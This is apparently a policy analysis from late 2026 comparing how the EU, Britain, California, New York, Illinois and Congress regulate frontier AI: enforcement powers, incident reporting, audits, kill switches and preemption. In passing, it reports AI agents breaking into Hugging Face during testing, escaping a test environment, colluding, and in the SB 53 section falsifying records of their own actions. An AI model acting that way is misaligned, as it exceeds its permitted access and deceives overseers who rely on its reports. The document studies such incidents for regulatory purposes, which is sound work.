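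Academics also advise on enforcement. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts who can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. According to the Commission's *AI scientific panel*, most members work in academia, and they nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who has long studied extreme risks, as chair. On October 9, 2026, the panel held a special meeting on loss of control, how far people can still monitor models, and AI that improves itself.

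### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, has sole authority over general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers meant to be used in sequence: requesting documents, evaluating the model, and ordering the company to act. The Commission's rules for evaluations and fining proceedings took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

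WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore pay up to €1.2 billion. That fine would deter it from skipping safety work to save €100 million only if it thought the chance of paying the full amount was above about 8%. Losing the European market could cost it far more. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said in September that the EU could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases".

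The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who represents some of the companies concerned. OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about their agents' break-ins, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Euronews report, describes the resulting investigation as the first test of the Act's limits.

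By late November the Commission was asking both companies for more details about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also summarises an open letter whose signatories include Stuart Russell, a co-author of both *Science* articles. The signatories want the Commission to go beyond information requests and use its stronger powers where necessary. They also complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and want officials to be able to check those declarations.

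The companies may not have broken the Act, even if their precautions were poor. Constantin reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission could point to the mention of development risks in Article 55, and to a recital under which developers should reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life. That argument is reasonable for a model that later goes on sale, but much weaker for one that a company keeps internal, such as the main model in the attack on Hugging Face.

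Staffing is also a problem. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports the size of the unit that evaluates models when enforcement began. If ten companies needed close attention, the unit would have fewer than four people for each, whereas Anthropic alone gave six METR employees access. The EU can also call on outside experts, but they can't replace permanent staff who know a company's systems.

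### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, which the EU adopted in July 2026, kept the duties on models with systemic risk and, according to the National Law Review, their original timetable. It mainly delayed the rules on high-risk uses of AI. The rules for uses such as hiring and credit decisions will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2028. As a result, the rules on powerful models, which were not in the 2021 proposal, came into force before most of the rules that the proposal was written to introduce.

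For general-purpose models, the Omnibus mostly changed supervision. The Commission could previously approve a code of practice and give it general validity across the EU. Now it only publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate, so it has lost one way of giving the Code more legal weight. The AI Office gained exclusive authority over most AI systems built on a model from the same corporate group. For example, if one subsidiary trains a model and another sells a chatbot based on it, the AI Office can supervise both. National authorities remain responsible for some areas, including critical infrastructure and policing.

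The Omnibus also entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources", but it gives no figure and leaves the normal budget procedure unchanged.

### Britain's missing law

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety and set up what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models with the companies' agreement. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation" for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In its first legislative programme, the party's new government promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation".

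That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the government would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties. No bill followed, and in February 2025 *The Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed it, partly to align with the new Trump administration. Existing laws on data protection, product safety and other subjects still apply, but a government spokesperson told Business Quarter that "we should not assume" they would always be enough (*UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that in October 2026 ministers still couldn't agree on how far new rules should go or which risks they should address.

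The House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British safeguards in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18. The missing safeguards include statutory access to models, independent checks of safety claims, controls on internal use, incident reporting, and a power to stop a dangerous system. Nearly all ten gaps correspond to measures that Anderljung and colleagues or Bengio and colleagues proposed, though that alone doesn't show where the committee got them. Labour members hold seven of the committee's 11 seats, so the criticism came largely from the government's own party.

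On December 6 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law to regulate frontier AI or slow it down. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that Reynolds also opposed requiring independent tests before release by law. Reynolds feared that Britain could lose access to the best models under such a law, and argued that no country could pass one alone. Officials also worried that AISI might lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator. Days before, the head of the intelligence service MI6 had called for testing before release to become the norm.

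Reynolds's fear has some basis, since Meta withheld certain models from the EU in 2024, blaming uncertainty about European regulations. But the cost of compliance alone would rarely drive a large company away. If a developer made a profit of £200 million a year in Britain and a law cost it £10 million, it would still be £190 million better off by staying. Delay is a more plausible danger. If each model had to wait three months for a British test, customers would fall three months behind even if no company left. Britain could avoid that by asking for the reports that companies already send to Brussels when they release a model. It would then be copying a law that 27 other countries apply rather than acting alone.

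AISI's early access is harder to protect. A law on products sold in Britain wouldn't necessarily reach an unreleased model in California, and a company annoyed by the law might stop volunteering such models. The voluntary tests are useful. AISI recently found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours. But the tests leave AISI dependent on the company's goodwill, as METR is at Anthropic. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

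The government has also sought some of these powers through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In October it proposed a new clause that would let ministers regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes the clause as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect the companies and test their systems. The proposal is hard to reconcile with Reynolds's warning, since a company that would leave over compulsory tests might also leave if ministers had the power to impose them.

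## How did American legislatures respond?

Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI by early December 2026, so the binding rules come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three are much milder than the bill that began the American debate, which California's governor vetoed in 2024.

### The bill California's governor rejected

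State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut it down completely. Before putting the model to use, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of American and international rules, notes that the bill also placed duties on companies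 that rent out computers.

This was close to what Anderljung and colleagues and Bengio and colleagues had proposed, except that no official had to approve a model. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the law. If the violation caused death, injury or damage, the penalty for a first offence could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used in training. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that is $10 million, or 2% of the $500 million in damage at which the bill counted a cyberattack as critical. The attorney general could also have sought damages, which would have been a much stronger deterrent.

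Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who helped write the consensus article in *Science*, publicly supported the bill. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who feared that it would harm academic research and discourage developers from releasing open models.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill picked out models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might become just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. Newsom also said the bill ignored whether a company used its model in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

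The first objection has some merit, as the protein model ESM3 shows, but it is a reason to cover more models rather than exempt the largest. The second is an argument for regulating AI through its uses, which would leave the gaps that Arbel and colleagues describe.

### From the expert report to SB 53

Newsom then asked Li, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead an expert report. Rishi Bommasani was one of its two lead writers. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* appeared in June 2025 and took no position on any particular bill.

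The report accepted an important part of the academic case, that lawmakers can act on a danger nobody has yet observed. It pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous harm. Like Casper and colleagues, it used the history of tobacco and fossil fuels to argue that companies may know more about a danger than they tell the public. Its remedies were mostly about information: more disclosure by developers, evaluation by outsiders, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents.

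Wiener turned much of this into SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. The legislature cited the expert report in its findings at the start of the statute. It listed AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as possible catastrophic risks, and stated that voluntary reporting had been too inconsistent to protect the public. It therefore adopted cautious versions of the first two premises of the academic argument.

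SB 53 makes the largest frontier developers publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. The largest must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This requirement is an advantage over the EU's AI Act. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

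SB 53 omits several of SB 1047's duties. It doesn't forbid developers from releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, or require them to be able to shut a model down. It imposes fines of up to $1 million per violation but creates no new right to damages. Carnegie Endowment (2025) had already reported in July that new state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047.

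Lawmakers most clearly rejected the experts' advice on outside evaluation. According to CSIS, legislators added mandatory third-party audits to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed them before the final vote. Developers now have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use them. Lawmakers therefore followed the experts' advice on transparency more fully than their advice on checking what companies disclose.

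SB 53 also keeps the earlier bill's compute threshold and applies its heaviest duties only to developers with large revenues. Newsom's objection about small, dangerous models therefore applies to it at least as strongly as to the vetoed bill. SB 53's findings acknowledge that further legislation may be needed for smaller developers. The main change was a lighter burden on developers. A mistake about which models to cover also does less harm when the law mostly requires documents, which makes Newsom's veto easier to reconcile with his decision to sign SB 53.

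### Would the law have covered the attack on Hugging Face?

SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Under the statute, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt, so that part of the definition probably doesn't apply to the attack.

Another part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Some of the agents falsified records of their actions, but deception doesn't count if it occurs in an evaluation designed to provoke it, and it must show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. ExploitGym tested hacking, not deception, so California could argue that the exception doesn't apply. OpenAI could answer that small falsifications in a trial don't prove a greater risk of mass death. One of the best-documented losses of control so far may therefore have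 fallen outside the main American law on the subject.

Federal drafters have tried different wording. The Future of Privacy Forum found that a June 2026 draft would have dropped the requirement of actual harm, but also the part about deception. A summary of the FRONTIER Act from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) lists both loss of control and deception, and does not require injury for loss of control. This is a better definition for a law meant to give early warning, because officials may learn the most from incidents in which nobody has been hurt yet.

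### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version would have barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing to changes that brought it close to SB 53 and removed the prohibition. CSIS reports that an even earlier version required third-party audits, which met fierce opposition. Like California, New York now asks developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

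The RAISE Act is stricter than SB 53 in some respects. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days unless someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations, and New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. But CSIS notes that the act has no whistleblower protection.

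Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It requires a framework, 72-hour reporting, whistleblower protection and outside audits. The two larger states had dropped the audit requirement from their own bills. Virginia considered licensing private auditors but enacted only a study of the idea, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

Charlie Bullock, who wrote *Radical Optionality* with Christoph Winter, doubts that Illinois can make its audits work. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he argues that AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, so auditors will compete to cause their customers the least trouble. The law requires auditors to be competent and follow accepted standards, but it gives no state agency explicit power to define these requirements. Bullock thinks a federal agency could set rules on conflicts of interest and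 revoke a bad auditor's licence. This is a persuasive argument for federal involvement, and it is also relevant to every federal bill that relies on private auditors.

### Congress after Mythos

In 2025 much of the federal debate was about stopping states from regulating AI. Republicans in the House proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have required the Department of Energy to test every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including for "scheming behavior", as Biometric Update reported.

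Attitudes changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find thousands of weaknesses in major operating systems by itself. The White House considered compulsory review before release, but in June it settled for an executive order creating a voluntary scheme. On June 12 it used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, a model of the same class. Bullock explains that, in practice, the company had to withdraw the model from the public altogether.

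Bullock considers this a strong reason to legislate, whether or not the decision was right. The government had used powers written for other purposes to improvise a licence for AI, and had given the company no due process. The argument doesn't depend on any estimate of the chance of extinction, and it should appeal even to people who dislike regulation, because the alternative to a statute may be an official's sudden order.

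Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, Roll Call (2026) reported. The bill took much of its approach from the state laws and added twice-yearly audits by licensed private bodies called independent verification organisations. It removed California's condition that a catastrophe must come from a single incident, so a series of smaller accidents might count. It would also have given the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) $100 million a year. That would pay for 60 evaluators at $500,000 each, roughly enough to place six at each leading developer, and leave $70 million for everything else.

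Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but found two important gaps. Auditors could report that a company's precautions were inadequate, yet it was unclear whether the company then had to improve them. And the draft protected only whistleblowers who reported violations of federal law, although a developer might create a serious danger without breaking any law.

The sponsors cut the draft to its main frontier AI provisions and introduced them on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and place the heaviest duties on the largest developers. It defines a developer's spending on AI development, presumably to help measure the developer's size. Ball and Ramakrishnan had recommended spending as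 a better test than training compute.

News of the break-in at Hugging Face came the same week. It couldn't have inspired most of the bill, since the June draft already included the audits and incident reports, but supporters soon cited it as a reason to pass the bill. A July release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office includes a statement mentioning an AI system that had just escaped its developer's testing environment. In August, one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, sought to add rules on containing models, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

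Members of Congress also revived the idea of compulsory shutdown switches, which the states had abandoned. CSIS, whose analysis ends in June 2026, concluded that the idea had lost support after SB 1047. On July 23 Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026)). Senator John Kennedy planned a similar bill in September.

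None of this produced a law. By September 17, committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

### Should federal law replace state law?

The Great American AI Act, a federal bill, would have preempted (overridden) for three years any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. State laws on the use of AI after release would have stayed in force, as would general laws such as negligence law.

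Supporters of preemption worry about a patchwork of state laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that many AI companies and Trump officials share this concern, and scholars at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, have long warned about it. A company can't easily train one model for Illinois and another for Texas, so the strictest state may set the rules for people who never voted for its legislators. Complying with different state laws is also hardest for small companies, which can afford fewer lawyers.

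The patchwork objection is weaker against the existing frontier laws than against state AI laws in general. California, New York and Illinois use similar definitions and exempt small developers from their main duties. A company that reported every serious incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours when lives were in danger, would meet all three states' deadlines. It would still have to arrange an audit for Illinois, but it could use the results everywhere. The patchwork would become a real burden if many more states adopted conflicting rules.

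Bullock would accept Congress replacing state rules on catastrophic risk with stronger federal ones. But no existing statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating" as the draft does, and Bullock expected courts to read the draft more broadly. Trahan's own office said the draft would override a California law on disclosing training data, which has little to do with catastrophe. The draft might also override a state law to protect children if that law required a developer to train a chatbot differently. Bullock concluded that the draft would do more harm than good unless its sponsors narrowed the preemption.

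Another critic, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, argued in a Roll Call story carried by ArcaMax that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter". The draft might also have blocked the ARCH Act, the model state bill on strict liability, because that bill is about frontier development and isn't a general law.

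The July bill was much narrower. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models, but left the states most of their authority over how people use AI. That is close to the exchange Bullock wanted, and Bullock praised the new bill in a sponsors' release reproduced by Capitol Releases.

Even a one-for-one exchange could leave a gap. State duties would end when the federal law took effect, but a new agency might need years to write good rules, and a commerce secretary who doubted the danger might never write them. Bullock notes that the current secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical of safety concerns. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state duty until an equivalent federal one was in force.

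By December, the three leading federal proposals had all dropped preemption of stronger state laws. Representative Sara Jacobs describes one of them as "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Dropping preemption protects the state laws but gives companies less reason to support a federal law, because they would have to obey both.

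### Three federal proposals in December 2026

Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19. Obernolte is still talking to Trahan but has not formally joined the new version. Also on November 19, Jacobs and two other representatives, one a Republican, released the outline of the SAFE AI Act, and a discussion draft followed. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. The most useful comparison of the three bills is *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

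The next table compares them with the state laws. A dash means that Hashim and colleagues don't discuss a measure in their comparison, but the bill may still contain it.

| Academic proposal | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in July version | — | Yes |
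| Outside audits | Yearly | Optional | Optional | Required | By private verifiers | By private verifiers | By government evaluators inside companies |
| Incident reporting | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | Yes, in July version | — | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | — | — | — |
| Prior approval | No, but a ban on release at unreasonable risk | No | No | No | No | Yes | Tests first; government may block release |
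| Power to halt | Developer must be able to shut model down | No | No | No | Government can block dangerous models | Government can block dangerous models | Same, plus emergency orders |
| Liability for harm | Damages and penalties, sought by the state | Fines only | Fines only | Fines only | — | — | Developer liable for a model's unintended actions against others |

The MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Anderljung and colleagues would have reserved this step for the most dangerous AI. According to Hashim and colleagues, the bill would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. A statute would at least make the standards public and give companies a regular procedure.

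The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Testing before internal use addresses the gap that the attack on Hugging Face exposed, and the evaluators wouldn't depend on the companies for their pay. But the government would have to recruit enough skilled people, which is the main difficulty with any plan of this kind.

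The bill is also the first of these to address the speed of AI development directly. CAISI could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or the resources used to develop them, and to keep people meaningfully involved. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. This rule is more flexible than the Sanders bill's ban because officials could loosen the limits as safety methods improved. But they would have to measure capability growth, and METR needed eleven weeks at Anthropic to produce an estimate that METR's own staff thought could be far from correct.

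The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would presumably have let Hugging Face recover its losses from OpenAI without relying on older laws. The rule seems less suited to misuse, where the model does what a criminal asks. Neither the outline nor Hashim and colleagues mention compulsory insurance, and without it a developer still couldn't pay for the largest catastrophes.

The bill's biggest weakness is delay. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. At the rate METR measured, a 27-hour time horizon would grow to about 860 hours in that time. Officials might have to use their emergency powers before they had the staff or test results to use them well.

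All three proposals also face a more immediate deadline, because unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in the next Congress. A White House task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, so the executive branch is again moving faster than the legislature.

### Who writes the standards?

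Under the laws now in force, developers mostly write their own safety standards. SB 53 requires a company to describe in a framework how it handles catastrophic risk, but sets no limit on that risk. The attorney general can act if the company breaks its framework or lies about it, but not because the framework is weak. Bullock cites xAI, which has complied by publishing a brief, general account of its practices.

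This can reward vagueness. Suppose one company promises to test its model for dangerous abilities every two weeks and once waits three weeks, while another promises only "appropriate" testing and does none for two months. The first has clearly broken its framework, while the second can argue that it hasn't, even though it took less care. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and explains it. SB 53 would therefore have allowed Anthropic to drop its promise to pause, though the public would have had a right to know about it.

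Jacobs objects to self-regulation in principle: "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." Bengio and colleagues also wanted governments to set the limits on risk.

The best argument for company-written standards is that officials don't yet know enough to write good ones. In the sponsors' release reproduced by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes private verification, argues that fixed rules can't keep up with AI. He would rather have verifiers compete. But competition improves audits only if verifiers lose business for missing dangers, and companies that choose their own verifiers may prefer the ones that miss more.

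The Great American AI Act offered a sensible compromise in which companies would write their own frameworks, but the Commerce Department could set minimum standards for their quality. The July FRONTIER Act gave the new under secretary 180 days to do so. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised version has no binding federal safety standards, so it remains closer to the state model. The SAFE AI Act is closer to what Bengio and colleagues propose, because models would have to meet government standards. Legislators might find a path between the two by following Schuett and colleagues' advice to start with principles and add detail later.

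### Where did the ideas come from?

The best evidence of academic influence is in California, where SB 53's findings cite the expert report, much of which academics wrote. Bullock found that some of the transparency provisions in the Great American AI Act, a federal draft, copied SB 53 almost word for word. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, describes the draft as raising leading state laws to national standards. Academic influence can therefore be traced through SB 53 to the federal draft, though it was mainly the case for transparency that carried over.

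Companies influenced the same provisions. According to SB 53's findings, major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. CSIS observes that the bills that became law were the ones that resembled existing industry practice. Legislators may have found the academic arguments convincing but enacted only the part that the largest companies could readily accept.

The stronger federal measures resemble academic proposals, but the evidence mostly doesn't show that those proposals influenced them. Bengio and colleagues proposed on-site auditors in 2024, and the SAFE AI Act would place evaluators inside companies. But Anthropic's chief executive has proposed this too, and Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, praised the idea while welcoming the companies' calls for regulation. Licensing also had support outside academia, since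 OpenAI openly advocated it in 2023. Government-licensed private verifiers resemble the "regulatory markets" that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019. A July bill from the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) defines frontier models partly by what someone could modify them to do, much as Anderljung and colleagues did, but a 2023 executive order had used similar wording.

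Events explain the timing better than any article does. The main academic proposals had been available since 2023 and 2024, but Congress paid them little attention until 2026. According to Bullock, Trahan wrote that she decided to support the June draft because of Mythos. Jacobs and Don Beyer both cite recent incidents as reasons for the SAFE AI Act, and Schiff wrote in September of developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". These incidents gave legislators a concrete example of a danger that academics had described mostly in theory, and legislators could choose from remedies that academics had already proposed.

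American legislatures have taken up some of the academic proposals but not others. None of the laws or bills in the table includes Weil's punitive damages for near misses or Cohen and colleagues' ban on long-term planning agents. Both measures would require a legislature to act against a harm that had not happened, and to do more than ask for information about it.
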